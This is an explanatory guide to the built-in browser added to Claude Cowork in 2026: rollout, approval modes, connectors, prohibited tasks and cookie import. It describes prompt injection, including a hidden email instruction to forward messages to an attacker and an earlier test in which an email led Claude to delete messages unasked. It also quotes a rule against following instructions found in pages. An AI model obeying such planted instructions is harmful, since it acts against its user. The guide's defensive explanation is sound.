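# The built-in browser in Claude Cowork

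## What Anthropic released and what it changed

On 26 August 2026 the AI company Anthropic added a web browser to Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The browser opens in a side panel of the Claude desktop app when a task involves a website. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, uses it to open and read pages, click, type and fill in forms. The user can watch or keep working in their everyday browser, whose tabs, bookmarks and passwords Claude does not see.

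Until then, Cowork had normally reached websites through Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets Claude work inside the user's own copy of Google's Chrome. That makes sense for a page the user already has open, but less so for a job like collecting the month's invoices from a supplier's site, where any browser would do. "A lot of web tasks don't need your browser, just a browser," Anthropic wrote in the launch post, *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*. The company's other examples were gathering research for a report and pulling numbers from a dashboard.

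Anthropic released the browser only to paying customers. It planned to roll it out over the following week to the Pro and Max plans, which are for individuals, and the Team plan, which is for organisations of up to 150 people. Once the browser arrived on those plans, it was on by default, with nothing to install. According to the launch-day version of Anthropic's help article *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, Enterprise customers could use it that day, but only if an owner, the person who controls an organisation's Claude settings, had enabled it. The browser runs on macOS and Windows, and in beta on Linux. People can also direct it from the Claude website or a phone if the desktop app on their computer is open and online.

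### The basic concepts

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as clicking and typing. A chatbot can explain how to turn receipts into a list of expenses. In Cowork, the user gives Claude access to a folder of receipt screenshots, and Claude makes the spreadsheet, planning the steps itself and reporting as it goes. Anthropic introduced the product in *Cowork* (2026), comparing the experience to "leaving messages for a coworker". In July 2026, the company reported in *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* that more than 90% of Cowork use was for something other than software development, and that business operations and content creation together made up roughly half of all use. Such work might include drafting a memo on the quarter's spending or turning a folder of contracts into a table of renewal dates.

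Much of that work depends on services outside the user's computer, and the most direct way for Claude to reach one is a connector, which links Claude to the service without a web page. With the Microsoft 365 connector, for example, Claude can search a mailbox and, where the organisation permits it, draft and send email without loading the Outlook website. But somebody has to build each connector, and plenty of software has none. Anthropic's usual examples are internal dashboards, old company systems and the portals suppliers use to issue invoices. People use these through a browser, so Claude has to do the same.

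Claude in Chrome is a browser extension, a small program that adds functions to a browser. It lets Claude see the page the user is on, click links, type, move between pages and fill in forms, all with the user's existing logins. Sites keep users logged in with cookies, small pieces of data stored in the browser. After someone enters a password, the site stores a login cookie, and the user doesn't have to enter the password again while that cookie is valid. This period is called a signed-in session. An agent in the user's own browser can therefore act under the user's name on every site where such a session is open. Claude's built-in browser stores its cookies separately and contains no logins until the user signs in there or imports cookies from another browser.

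This matters for safety because of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a page, email or document are meant to make an agent act against its user's wishes. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a user asks Claude to draft replies to some emails, one of which contains a hidden instruction to forward the others to an attacker. The user may never see the instruction, but Claude reads it with the rest of the message and has to recognise that it did not come from the user. Like the extension, the built-in browser carries this risk, which Anthropic acknowledged at launch.

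### From a Chrome pilot to a browser in the app

The built-in browser came a year to the day after Anthropic first released an agent for Chrome. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, which announced that earlier release, the company called AI that uses a browser "inevitable" because so much work happens in browsers. But Anthropic started with just 1,000 subscribers. In its own tests, a malicious email had led Claude to delete a user's messages without asking. New defences stopped that attack, but Anthropic wanted to learn more from real use before it let more people in. It then widened access in steps over four months, according to the dates in *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025).

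Cowork began separately, after Anthropic noticed that programmers were using Claude Code, its agent for programming, for almost everything else too. Cowork put the same underlying technology into the desktop app for people who do not write code. The early version worked on files in a folder and through connectors, and users had to pair it with the Chrome extension for tasks on the web. In March 2026 Anthropic added computer use, which lets Claude operate the mouse and keyboard on the user's own screen, including in any browser open there. The company treats this as a last resort because it is slower and less precise than a direct connection. Computer use also has Claude work in the user's own browser, so it did not help people who wanted to keep Claude out of that browser.

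| Date | Claude in Chrome | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | Pilot with 1,000 Max subscribers | |
| 16 September 2025 | Expansion to 10,000 Max subscribers | |
| 24 November 2025 | Beta for all Max subscribers | |
| 18 December 2025 | Beta for all paid plans | |
| 12 January 2026 | | Preview for Max subscribers, macOS only |
| 16–23 January 2026 | | Preview for Pro, then Team and Enterprise |
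| 10 February 2026 | | Preview on Windows |
| 9 April 2026 | | General release on macOS and Windows |
| 7 July 2026 | | Start of the web and mobile versions |
| August 2026 | Side panel becomes a Cowork session | |
| 26 August 2026 | General release on all paid plans | Built-in browser |
| 16 September 2026 | | Start of the merger with chat |

In April, Anthropic moved Cowork from preview to general release on every paid plan, which it announced in *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*. A bigger change came in July, when Anthropic let sessions run in its cloud. Cowork had previously run on the user's laptop, and work stopped when the laptop closed. Users could now start a task at a desk and check on it from a phone, and scheduled tasks could run with no device on.

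The built-in browser runs on the user's computer, inside the desktop app, but the session that directs it runs in the cloud. If the user closes their laptop partway through a job, Claude can keep writing a report, for example, but cannot use the built-in browser to fetch more invoices.

Claude Code in the desktop app received a built-in browser about seven weeks before Cowork did. Anthropic described it in *Week 28 · July 6–10, 2026* (2026) as a way for Claude to pull up documentation, designs or any other site. The two browsers have separate settings, so an organisation that turns off Cowork's does not also turn off Claude Code's.

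By the time the built-in browser appeared, users could already reach Cowork through the Chrome extension. Claude in Chrome has a side panel where the user types instructions next to the web page. Conversations there used to be separate from those in the Claude apps. In August 2026 the panel became a Cowork session, with the same history, connectors and skills (reusable instructions for particular kinds of work). Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* gives the example of a budget spreadsheet for which Claude collects amounts and dates from several suppliers' portals in Chrome. The user later opens the same session in the desktop app to add files from the computer.

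### The extension did not go away

Anthropic kept the Chrome extension available when it released the built-in browser, though readers of the press coverage could easily have concluded that the browser replaced it. The headline of The Next Web's *Claude now has its own browser* (2026) continued "and no longer needs the Chrome extension", and the article said users who prefer the extension can revert to it in settings. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* (2026) opened by saying that Claude "no longer needs to borrow your browser". Both articles are correct about what Claude no longer needs.

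Claude in Chrome became generally available on the same day, on every paid plan, after eight months of beta testing on those plans, which suggests that Anthropic did not plan to retire it. That day, Anthropic also began letting Claude take actions in Chrome without asking for approval each time, while a second model checks each action against the user's request. The extension remained the default for web tasks in Cowork for people who already used it, and the built-in browser became the default for everyone else.

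Before 26 August, anyone who wanted Cowork to work through a website had to install the Claude in Chrome extension or let Claude take over the screen. The built-in browser removed that requirement. People who use only Safari or Firefox probably gained the most, because they had to set up Chrome before they could use the extension, which does not run on mobile or on other browsers built from Chrome's underlying code. People who mostly use Chrome and mainly want help with the page in front of them gained rather little. Anthropic still recommends the extension to them, for instance for working through an inbox or updating a customer database. Users without the desktop app also still need the extension to give Claude a browser on the web.

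The Next Web's report made two smaller errors. It said the browser was on by default for Enterprise customers, which was not yet true, and it described the browser as a tool for fetching public information, which overlooks the option to import logins. It correctly reported that OpenAI had shut down its standalone browser, Atlas, that same month.

### Changes since August

On 16 September 2026, three weeks after the launch, Anthropic announced in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* that it would merge the two, starting with the Pro and Max plans. Users had been choosing between a chat and a Cowork task before they typed anything. In the merged version, they write what they want, and Claude uses Cowork's abilities when the request calls for them. Hall (2026) reported in *Anthropic merging Claude Cowork with chat* that the change cut the number of modes in the app from three to two.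 Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant*, described it as part of a larger plan to build a "superapp", a single program for many kinds of work.

The merger is still under way. In early October Anthropic told administrators that Team and Enterprise organisations would keep chat and Cowork as they were. By late November those organisations could also have the merged version if someone turned on a setting for it, and at the start of December Anthropic's product page, *Claude Cowork*, still described a gradual rollout. Users at some companies may therefore see a "Cowork" option beside the message box while users at others don't, but both can have the built-in browser. The choice of browser is also still listed under "Cowork" in the settings menu.

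The browser has also changed, but the changes can be found only by comparing older and newer help pages. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), which run to 12 November, contain no entry for the built-in browser, not even for its launch. The largest change affects Enterprise customers. At launch, their owners had to turn the browser on. By 5 October, according to Anthropic's *Set up browser use in Claude Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans*, it turned on by default unless an owner had turned it off, except at organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American law on health data. An administrator who read the announcement in August, decided to wait and did nothing more could therefore have ended up with the browser switched on.

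The other differences are smaller. The late-November version of *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* adds Ultra, a $200-a-month plan for heavy individual use, to the plans that include the browser. Anthropic has also extended cookie import to more browsers and let owners switch it off. Its main safety advice, unchanged since the first day, is to start with trusted sites and not to use either browser for financial accounts, medical information or other people's personal data.

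## Choosing a browser and handing over a web task

Many tasks that involve an online service don't need a browser. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude first looks for a connector, which Anthropic calls "the fastest and most reliable path". With a connector, for instance, Claude can pull messages from the workplace chat service Slack in seconds. If there is no connector, Claude tries a browser next and operates the user's screen last.

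Claude can also search the web and fetch pages without a browser. Those tools run on Anthropic's servers, so they work while the user's computer is off. But Claude can fetch only pages from search results or at addresses the user has shared, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*. That is enough to look up a shop's opening hours, but a browser is for sites where somebody has to log in, set a filter or click through several pages.

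The choice between the two browsers depends mostly on whether the user already has the page open. The Claude in Chrome extension suits work on an open page, such as a customer record, while the built-in browser suits a task the user wants to hand off, such as gathering prices from ten suppliers. Claude has the same browsing abilities in both.

| Route | Use it for | Advantages | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
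| Connector | A service that has one, such as Gmail or Slack | Fastest and most reliable, with no web pages to click through | Many portals and internal systems have none |
| Built-in browser | Web work to hand off | Nothing to install, and the user's own browser stays free | Needs the desktop app, and starts without the user's logins |
| Claude in Chrome | A page already open in a signed-in account | Sees the page and uses existing logins | Works only in Chrome, with the user's real accounts |

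The extension also has some features of its own. Users can drag several open tabs into a group for Claude to compare, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. On macOS, the password manager 1Password can fill in a login for Claude once the user approves. This feature is still in beta.

A connector can be less closely supervised than the browser. If the user has set one of the connector's tools to "Always allow", that tool usually runs without the automated safety check that Claude's browser actions go through in automatic mode. A user might prefer the "Always ask" setting for a connector that can send email, though Anthropic is still rolling that setting out.

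### Defaults and what happens when a browser is unavailable

Claude in Chrome remains the default for people who already use it, and the built-in browser is the default for everyone else. Users can change the default in the desktop app by going to Settings > Cowork and choosing "Built-in browser" or "Chrome (Claude in Chrome)" under "Preferred browser". If one of the options is missing, the organisation's owner has probably turned that browser off.

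Users can also ask for the other browser in a particular task. Naming a browser has a second effect, which appears when that browser isn't available:

- If the user asked for something on the web without naming a browser, Claude tells them that the preferred one is unavailable and continues with the other.
- If the user named a browser, Claude tells them it is unavailable and asks before using the other.

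This matters most to people who chose the built-in browser to keep Claude out of their own accounts but still have the Chrome extension installed. Suppose one of them asks for some prices from a phone while the desktop app at home is closed. Claude could report that the built-in browser is unavailable and continue in Chrome, where the person is signed in to email and other accounts. If the request includes "use the built-in browser", Claude has to ask before switching to Chrome. Someone who never wants Claude in their own Chrome can remove the extension.

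The opposite switch is less worrying but can still hold up a task. If Claude in Chrome is unavailable and Claude moves to the built-in browser, it may reach a login page, because that browser doesn't have the user's Chrome logins.

The preference also applies to tasks that people start on the web or a phone. The built-in browser needs the desktop app open for these tasks, but Anthropic's help pages conflict on whether Claude in Chrome does too. According to the article on the built-in browser, Claude in Chrome can work with the app closed as long as the session is connected to a desktop. But *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says Claude needs the app open whenever it controls a browser as part of a task. Leaving the app open is safer in either case.

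### A task from request to result

To start a task, the user selects "Cowork" in the message box and describes the result they want. Users with the merged version of Claude can start typing without selecting "Cowork". Claude may ask a question or two before it starts. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes how Claude may also split a large job into parts and work on them at the same time.

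When Claude needs a website, the browser opens in a panel beside the conversation. The first time this happens, the user sees an option to import logins from another browser, which they can ignore. They can also sign in to a site directly in the panel.

Claude asks for permission before it acts on a site for the first time. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists the choices as "Allow all for this website", "Allow this time only" and "Deny". The guide covers the extension, but the built-in browser has the same kind of permission request. Allowing a whole site saves a lot of clicking, but it also covers pages unrelated to the task, such as the account settings, so Anthropic recommends it only for sites the user completely trusts. Even then, according to the guide, Claude asks again before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information, or granting an authorisation,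 such as giving another app access to the account.

How often Claude asks about other actions depends on the approval mode, which the user can change beside the message box.

| Mode | When Claude pauses | Who or what reviews the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Before each action | The user |
| Auto | When an automated check blocks an action and Claude finds no safer way | The automated check |
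| Skip | Almost never | Nobody |

In the merged version, the message box offers only Auto and Manual. Auto is becoming the default on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, while Enterprise plans start in Manual. If the check keeps blocking Claude's actions, Claude goes back to asking about every step, so a user who suddenly gets a stream of requests in Auto should look at what Claude has been trying to do before clicking "Allow".

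Anthropic recommends Manual when the task involves a sensitive account, when Claude is working on a site for the first time, or when a mistake would be hard to undo, as with a message sent to a customer. Auto makes more sense for a task like comparing printer specifications, where Claude may open dozens of pages and approving each click would take nearly as long as doing the work. Skip is hard to justify on the open web, since Anthropic recommends it only when the user completely trusts everything involved in the task.

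Once it has permission, Claude reads the page, clicks, types and moves on to the next page. The user can watch this in the panel or do something else. They can also add an instruction partway through, for example to leave out a supplier. Links in the conversation open in the same panel, so the user can easily check where a figure came from.

Anthropic doesn't expect users to check every command. It suggests watching for signs that Claude has strayed from the task, such as opening a site the user never mentioned or asking for sensitive information. If that happens, the user should stop the task immediately. Stopping won't undo a form that Claude has already submitted, so the user may also want to check the site afterwards.

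At the end of a task, Claude delivers its files to the session, where the user can preview and download them. Any other files it made or downloaded along the way are lost when the session ends, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. Someone who wants the original invoices as well as a spreadsheet of them should ask for both at the start.

### Why the desktop app has to stay open

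The session runs in the cloud but the browser runs on the user's computer, so the session has to go through the desktop app to open a page. It can't do that if the app is closed or the computer is offline. For a long job, the user may need to change the computer's power settings to keep it from sleeping.

This split has affected more people since 6 October 2026, when Anthropic moved all new Cowork tasks on Pro, Max and Ultra plans to the cloud. Before then, users on those plans could choose to run tasks only on their own computer. Anthropic now directs people who want that to Claude Code in the desktop app.

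The cloud environment in which Claude works can't reach the user's home or company network. But a browser running on the user's computer should be able to open an internal dashboard that works only on the office network, if the company allows it.

The user can steer a task from the Claude mobile app, but the browser runs on their computer, which must stay awake with the Claude app open. They can open the same session on their phone to follow the progress, answer Claude's questions, approve sites or change the instructions. Claude sends a notification when it finishes or needs an answer.

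It can still be better to start a task on the desktop, because Claude can save files to a folder on the computer only if the session started there or the task is scheduled. Anthropic runs scheduled tasks in the cloud, so they don't need a device to be online, but a task that uses the built-in browser needs the desktop app to be open at the scheduled time. Nobody may be watching when the task runs, so Anthropic advises against scheduling anything that sends messages, makes purchases or is otherwise hard to undo.

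### An example: one month's invoices from three suppliers

The following illustration works through Anthropic's invoice example, with invented suppliers and figures. A bookkeeper needs the November invoices from a packaging company, a courier and a web host. Each supplier has its own portal, and none has a connector. The bookkeeper opens Cowork on the desktop and writes:

> Use the built-in browser. Collect every invoice dated 1 to 30 November 2026 from the three supplier portals listed below. Make a spreadsheet with one row per invoice and columns for supplier, account name shown on the page, invoice number, date, total including tax, currency, and a link to the source page. Give me the PDFs as well. Check whether each list of invoices continues on another page. Don't pay, approve or change anything. If you reach a login page or a CAPTCHA, stop and ask me.

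Naming the browser prevents Claude from moving to the bookkeeper's own Chrome without asking. The account name and the links will help with checking later. The work then involves several choices:

1. **Connector or browser.** The bookkeeper looks through Claude's connectors and finds none for these suppliers. If they also sent their invoices by email, a mail connector would probably be quicker than three portals.
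2. **Which browser.** None of the portals is open, and the bookkeeper wants to keep using Chrome for other work, so the built-in browser fits.
3. **Approval mode.** Claude hasn't worked on these sites before, so the bookkeeper chooses Manual. If the first month goes well, Auto may be enough for the next.
4. **Signing in.** The bookkeeper logs in to each portal in the panel and checks that it shows the right company. The packaging supplier offers a login that can view invoices but not pay them, which is the better one to use.
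5. **Site permission.** The bookkeeper allows all actions on the packaging and web-hosting portals. The courier's portal can also change payment details, so there the bookkeeper approves one action at a time.
6. **Collecting the invoices.** Claude filters each list by date, opens the invoices and copies the details. It asks before downloading the PDFs.
7. **Delivery.** Claude puts the spreadsheet and the PDFs in the session.

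The bookkeeper now opens each portal's monthly statement and compares its total with the spreadsheet.

| Supplier | Total in Claude's spreadsheet | Total on the portal | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Packaging company | $2,127.70 | $2,064.70 | +$63.00 |
| Courier | $391.25 | $465.75 | −$74.50 |
| Web host | $54.00 | $54.00 | $0.00 |
| All three | $2,572.95 | $2,584.45 | −$11.50 |

In the packaging company's rows, Claude has entered an invoice for $318.50 as $381.50. Despite the reminder in the prompt, it has also missed a $74.50 courier invoice on the second page of the list. The two mistakes nearly cancel out, so a bookkeeper who compared only the grand totals would see a gap of $11.50 and might mistake it for a bank fee. Comparing the totals for each supplier shows both mistakes.

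If a portal has no monthly total, the bookkeeper can count the invoices in its list and compare each PDF with its row in the spreadsheet. For eight invoices, that takes a few minutes. Asking Claude to check the spreadsheet is also worthwhile, but Claude could misread the same figure or miss the same page again. The total at the bottom of the spreadsheet can't reveal these mistakes because it only adds up what Claude entered.

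### When a task goes wrong

Some failures stop the task, while others leave a result that looks finished. The table lists the signs users are most likely to see.

| Problem | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop app closed or offline | Claude reports that the browser is unavailable, switches to Chrome, or delivers a result with some sites missing | Reopen the app and ask Claude to continue |
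| Expired login | A login page appears where the account should be | Sign in again in the panel |
| CAPTCHA, a puzzle that tells people from programs | Claude stops at the puzzle | Solve it in person, then let Claude continue |
| Site refuses automated access | A security message, endless loading, or clicks that do nothing | Export the data by hand or ask the site's owner for another route |
| Wrong account | The figures look normal but belong to another company or branch | Compare the account name with the request |
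| Misread figures | The spreadsheet looks complete | Compare the totals with the source pages |

A site that refuses automated access may still look fine to the user. One user of Cursor, a code editor with its own built-in browser, described such a case in *Built-in browser tab gets stuck on Vercel-hosted websites*. The pages seemed to load, but the agent's commands failed because the web host Vercel was running a security check. The agent refused when the user asked it to get round the check. Users of Claude's browser could run into the same kind of check. Anthropic prohibits Claude from bypassing CAPTCHAs, so asking it to get round one shouldn't work.

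Claude can sometimes collect data from sites that resist automated collection. MindStudio's *How to Use Claude Co-work's Built-In Browser for Real Work* describes a test in which Claude used the built-in browser to compile a report from a list of accounts on the social network X, which MindStudio counts among such sites. MindStudio expects results to vary from site to site. Even when Claude can access a site, the site's terms may not allow it, and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* makes the user responsible for respecting those terms, including any restrictions on automated access.

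Using the wrong account or misreading figures is more dangerous than hitting a CAPTCHA because neither error interrupts the task. For example, a consultant with logins for two clients at the same supplier could get an accurate list of the wrong client's invoices. Asking Claude to record the account name from each page makes that mistake much easier to spot.

### Prohibited and discouraged tasks

Anthropic wrote its most detailed rules for Claude in Chrome, but the same guidance applies to the built-in browser. Some tasks are off limits whatever the user has approved, and others need the user's explicit permission in every mode. Anthropic also strongly advises against other tasks that Claude may still be able to carry out.

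| Rule | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Trading and other financial transactions, purchases, investment or financial advice, creating accounts, handling sensitive card or ID data, bypassing CAPTCHAs, collecting facial images, downloading files from untrusted sources, changing system files, following instructions found in emails or web pages |
| Blocked sites | Adult sites and known sources of pirated content |
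| Only with the user's explicit permission | Opening financial sites, entering information that might be sensitive, granting authorisations, changing permission settings, permanently deleting emails, files or messages |
| Strongly discouraged | Managing financial accounts, processing medical information, handling legal documents or contracts, using work accounts with sensitive company data, working on sites with other people's personal information |

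The rule on emails and web pages defends against prompt injection, but it could also interfere with ordinary work. For example, a manager might email an assistant a list of changes to make on the company website. The assistant can read the list and paste it into the request, rather than telling Claude to follow the email, so that the instructions come from the user.

Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about purchases. The permissions guide prohibits them, while the August post on the Chrome side panel says Claude asks before making one, which implies that it sometimes can. Users shouldn't rely on Claude either to make a purchase or to refuse one.

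Anthropic has relaxed its rule against permanent deletion. The August version of its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibited it altogether, but by late November Claude could do it with explicit permission. A user who lets Claude tidy an inbox should read each deletion request carefully, because approving one can erase messages for good.

The discouraged tasks include checking a bank balance or a medical test result. Claude might not refuse them, and Anthropic holds the user responsible for what Claude does on their behalf. On 5 November 2026, Anthropic began rolling out Personal Finance, a beta that lets individual subscribers in the United States link bank, card, loan and investment accounts to Claude. They can then ask about their balances and spending without sending Claude to the bank's website.

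Anthropic promotes the browser for collecting invoices, but its advice on work accounts with sensitive data would rule out some suppliers' portals. A user could reasonably start with a page that lists last month's packaging orders, but not with a portal that also holds staff records or can send payments.

### Speed, reliability and usage limits

There is little independent evidence of how well the built-in browser performs. An article by MindStudio, which sells its own AI tools, gives one timing. Claude took about 20 minutes to click through shops' websites for alternatives to a product in a picture, such as a shoe, and reportedly found more options than a standard search. MindStudio doesn't say how many times anyone ran the task or how many of the suggestions were good, and the article appears to rely partly on other people's demonstrations. Twenty minutes is a long time to sit and watch,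 but the wait matters much less if the user is doing something else.

The same article suggests having Claude pull figures from YouTube Studio, the dashboard for video creators, or check each week whether software subscriptions are worth keeping. These are sensible uses for a browser, but the article gives no error rates for them. Users will have to test whether Claude can read a particular dashboard reliably, ideally on a month for which they already have the correct figures.

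Early users also had trouble getting access to the browser. Voorhees (2026) wrote *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork* the day after launch without having access. MindStudio reported that some accounts lacked the browser regardless of plan or country. Both reports fit a gradual rollout, but that should no longer explain a missing browser in December. The cause is now more likely to be an old version of the app or an organisation's settings.

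Browser tasks count toward the same usage allowance as the rest of a user's work with Claude. Each step uses some of the allowance, so visiting three portals uses more than asking a quick question. Anthropic suggests grouping related work into one task and starting a new conversation for anything unrelated. The bookkeeper in the example would do better to cover all three suppliers in one task and use a new conversation for the printer manufacturer's website.

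Auto may use more of the allowance than Manual. In August, Anthropic warned that it did, because of the extra checking. The permissions guide no longer included that warning by late November, but nothing in the guide shows whether Auto still used more. Usage also depends on the sites and the length of the task. A user who plans to repeat a job every month can check Settings > Usage before and after the first run to see how much of the allowance it uses.

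## Signing Claude in to websites

The built-in browser starts without the user's logins, so a supplier's portal that opens straight to the user's account in Chrome will show a login page in Claude's panel. The user can sign in there by hand or import cookies from another browser. Claude can then use the account much as the user could, subject to the permission requests and automated checks.

### Signing in by hand

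When Claude reaches a login page, the user clicks into the panel and enters the username, password and any one-time code. This works on every operating system the browser supports and rarely takes more than a minute per site. The user can also choose a view-only login for Claude, whereas importing the cookie would bring over whichever login the user's own browser has.

Users should type passwords into the web page and never into the conversation, which becomes part of the session's history. Anthropic warns users of Claude in Chrome that Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and that anything visible there becomes part of the conversation. The built-in browser has the same browsing abilities, so the warning probably applies to it too. Most sites show a password as dots, but a user who clicks "Show password" or leaves a page of account-recovery codes open could expose the password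 or codes to Claude. ChatGPT separates the login step from the model's activity, according to Voorhees.

Anthropic says buttons such as "Sign in with Google" work in Claude Code's browser. They probably work in Cowork's too, though the Cowork help article doesn't mention them. Using one to sign in to a supplier's portal usually leaves the browser signed in to Google as well, which may give Claude access to Gmail and Google Drive. Signing in with a separate password for the portal avoids this.

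### Why a copied cookie works without the password

Importing a cookie copies the result of a login but not the password. A login cookie usually contains a long random identifier. According to help pages from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, the browser sends this identifier back to the site with each request, which keeps the user logged in. If Claude's browser has a copy of the cookie, it sends the same identifier, and the site usually opens the account without asking for the password or a second check, such as a code sent to a phone.

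*Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains that malware can copy cookies from a victim's computer, which lets attackers enter the victim's accounts without the passwords. So Anthropic's assurance that Claude never sees the passwords in the user's own browser, though accurate, doesn't limit what Claude can do with an imported login. Many sites do limit it by asking for the password again before a change of password or payment details.

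The site also sets how long the cookie works. A bank might end a session after ten idle minutes, while a shop might keep one open for months. Signing out, changing the password, or a security check that flags an unfamiliar browser can end the session early. The built-in browser's traffic comes from the user's own computer, as Anthropic tells administrators, so the login shouldn't appear to come from another city.

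Imported logins may become less dependable as browser makers take measures against cookie theft. Ackerman and his co-authors describe a Google system that ties a session to one device. Chrome uses the computer's security hardware to create a secret key that nobody can copy off the device, and the site issues only short-lived cookies. To get a new cookie, Chrome has to prove that it still has the key, so someone who copies a cookie can't renew it when it expires.

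Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that this protection was on by default for its Workspace customers in Chrome on Windows. This doesn't affect Claude's import, which doesn't support Chrome on Windows. But Google also planned to bring the protection to macOS, where Claude can import from Chrome. A Google login imported there could then stop working soon after the import, unless Anthropic finds a way to support DBSC.

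### Importing cookies

1. Give Claude a task that needs a website. The first time the built-in browser opens, it shows the option "Stay signed in to your sites".
2. Click "Import cookies" and choose the browser to copy from.
3. Go through the list of sites and clear every one that Claude doesn't need.
4. Confirm the import.

According to Anthropic, the import brings over cookies and other data that sites have stored in the browser. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can turn the import off. The option then doesn't appear, and users have to sign in by hand.

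The choice of browsers depends on the operating system, and it has grown since the launch:

| System | At launch, 26 August 2026 | By 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | Chrome, Edge, Firefox | Chrome, Edge, Brave, Chromium, Firefox |
| Windows | Firefox | Firefox |
| Linux (beta) | Firefox | Chrome, Edge, Brave, Chromium, Firefox |
| Safari, on macOS | No import | No import |

Anthropic doesn't explain why Windows users can import only from Firefox. The likely reason is how the other browsers encrypt cookies on Windows. This is an inference, since the browser makers' documentation doesn't mention Claude, but it fits the table well.

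Until 2024, Chrome on Windows protected cookies with a system feature that kept out other users of the computer but not other programs running under the same user's account. Google (2024) then introduced a stricter method in Chrome 127. A service with system-level rights checks which app is requesting the data, and decryption fails for any app other than Chrome. Google designed the check to stop malware, but it also applies to the Claude desktop app. Edge uses the same protection on Windows but not on macOS, according to Microsoft's *Enable Application Bound Encryption*.

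Firefox has stored its cookies without encryption. Anyone with access to the files can read them, according to Wipper, in *[meta] Encrypt sensitive storage*, an entry in Mozilla's public list of Firefox bugs and planned changes. That makes Firefox the easiest browser to import from on any system.

This explanation fits the Mac slightly less well, because Google says the macOS Keychain, where Chrome keeps its encryption key, ties data to a particular app in much the same way. But macOS can ask the user whether to let a second app use a Keychain item, which would explain why a Chrome import can work there.

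An administrator can turn off Edge's protection on Windows, for instance if another program legitimately needs Edge's data. Microsoft warns that hostile apps could then retrieve the encryption keys. There is no reason to do this for Claude, which doesn't offer an import from Edge on Windows.

Mozilla called Firefox's unencrypted cookies a well-known issue in 2025, and by June 2026 Wipper was working on encrypting them. If Firefox starts encrypting cookies, Anthropic may have to adapt the Firefox import or drop it on Windows.

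For now, Windows users who work in Chrome or Edge are better off signing in by hand. Setting up Firefox just for the import wouldn't save them any work, because they would first have to sign in to each site in Firefox.

### Every site now starts selected

At launch, the import left out banking, email and single sign-on sites unless the user chose them. Single sign-on is a login, often run by an employer, that opens many separate services. A user who accepted the import's defaults in August therefore kept the logins that give the most access out of Claude's browser.

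According to Anthropic, this had changed by 25 November, and every site in the list is now selected by default, including those three kinds, which now have labels and appear first. A user who clicks through without changing the selection copies everything.

Anthropic doesn't date or explain the change in its help article, or mention it in its release notes. It describes the old default in its launch post, so someone who relies on that post could import a bank login by accident. The old default protected even people who didn't read the list, whereas putting the sensitive sites at the top helps only those who do, though it may draw more attention to those sites than unchecked boxes scattered further down. The new default is also odd because Anthropic strongly advises against using this browser to manage financial accounts.

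Users now have to clear the labelled sites themselves and then check the rest of the list, because the labels cover only the three kinds of site. A patient portal, a payroll service or a shop with a saved card may have no label. The list could be very long in a browser that someone has used for years. Anyone who needs only two or three logins will probably find it quicker and safer to skip the import and sign in by hand.

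Some press coverage missed the cookie import. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Quietly Cutting Google Out of the Equation* reported that the browser had no access to logins for email, banking and other services unless the user entered them manually, and The Next Web made the same mistake. Anthropic had described the import in its launch post, and Voorhees and eWeek reported it correctly. Readers of the mistaken articles might assume that Claude can't reach their email because they never typed the password into its browser, but importing cookies without checking the list would be enough to give it access.

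### How long a login lasts and how to remove it

After a user signs in to a website in the built-in browser, Claude can use that login in later Cowork sessions on the same computer, however the user signed in. This is convenient for a monthly invoice job, since the user may not have to sign in again each month. But the browser also stays signed in during unrelated work. For example, Claude might use a supplier portal on Monday, then compare prices on unfamiliar websites on Thursday while still signed in to the portal. If a hidden instruction on one of those websites misled Claude, it could access the user's account on the portal.

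A login works only on the computer where the user signed in. Signing in on an office desktop doesn't sign Claude in on a home laptop. But if the browser is running on the desktop, a task that the user directs from a phone can use the desktop's logins.

There are several ways to remove a login, with different effects:

| Action | What happens to Claude's access | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sign out of the site in Claude's panel | Ends for that site | May also end the session in the user's own browser, if the login came from there |
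| Clear the built-in browser's data | Ends for every site where Claude relied on a stored login | None in the user's own browser |
| End all sessions in the site's security settings | Normally ends for that site | Signs the user out on other devices too |
| Turn off cookie import for an organisation | Continues | Prevents new imports only |

The side effect in the first row is possible because, after an import, both browsers hold cookies with the same identifier. If the site cancels that identifier when the user signs out in one browser, the copy in the other stops working too. Some sites only delete the cookie from the browser where the user signs out, so the other browser may still be signed in and is worth checking.

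Anthropic mentions clearing the browsing data in its instructions for administrators but doesn't give the steps for Cowork. In Claude Code's version of the browser, "Clear browsing data" is in the ⋮ menu of the browser pane, so it may be in the same place in Cowork. Claude Code's menu also has a "Keep cookies" setting, which controls whether the browser stays logged in to websites after the user quits the app. Anthropic doesn't describe an equivalent for Cowork, so quitting the app may not sign Claude out.

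Clearing the data deletes Claude's copy of a cookie, but the site may still accept any other copy. Clearing is usually enough at the end of a project, but a user who thinks someone has stolen the login should also end all sessions in the site's own settings and change the password. To check that a removal worked, the user can open the site in Claude's panel, where a login page should appear.

### 1Password for Claude

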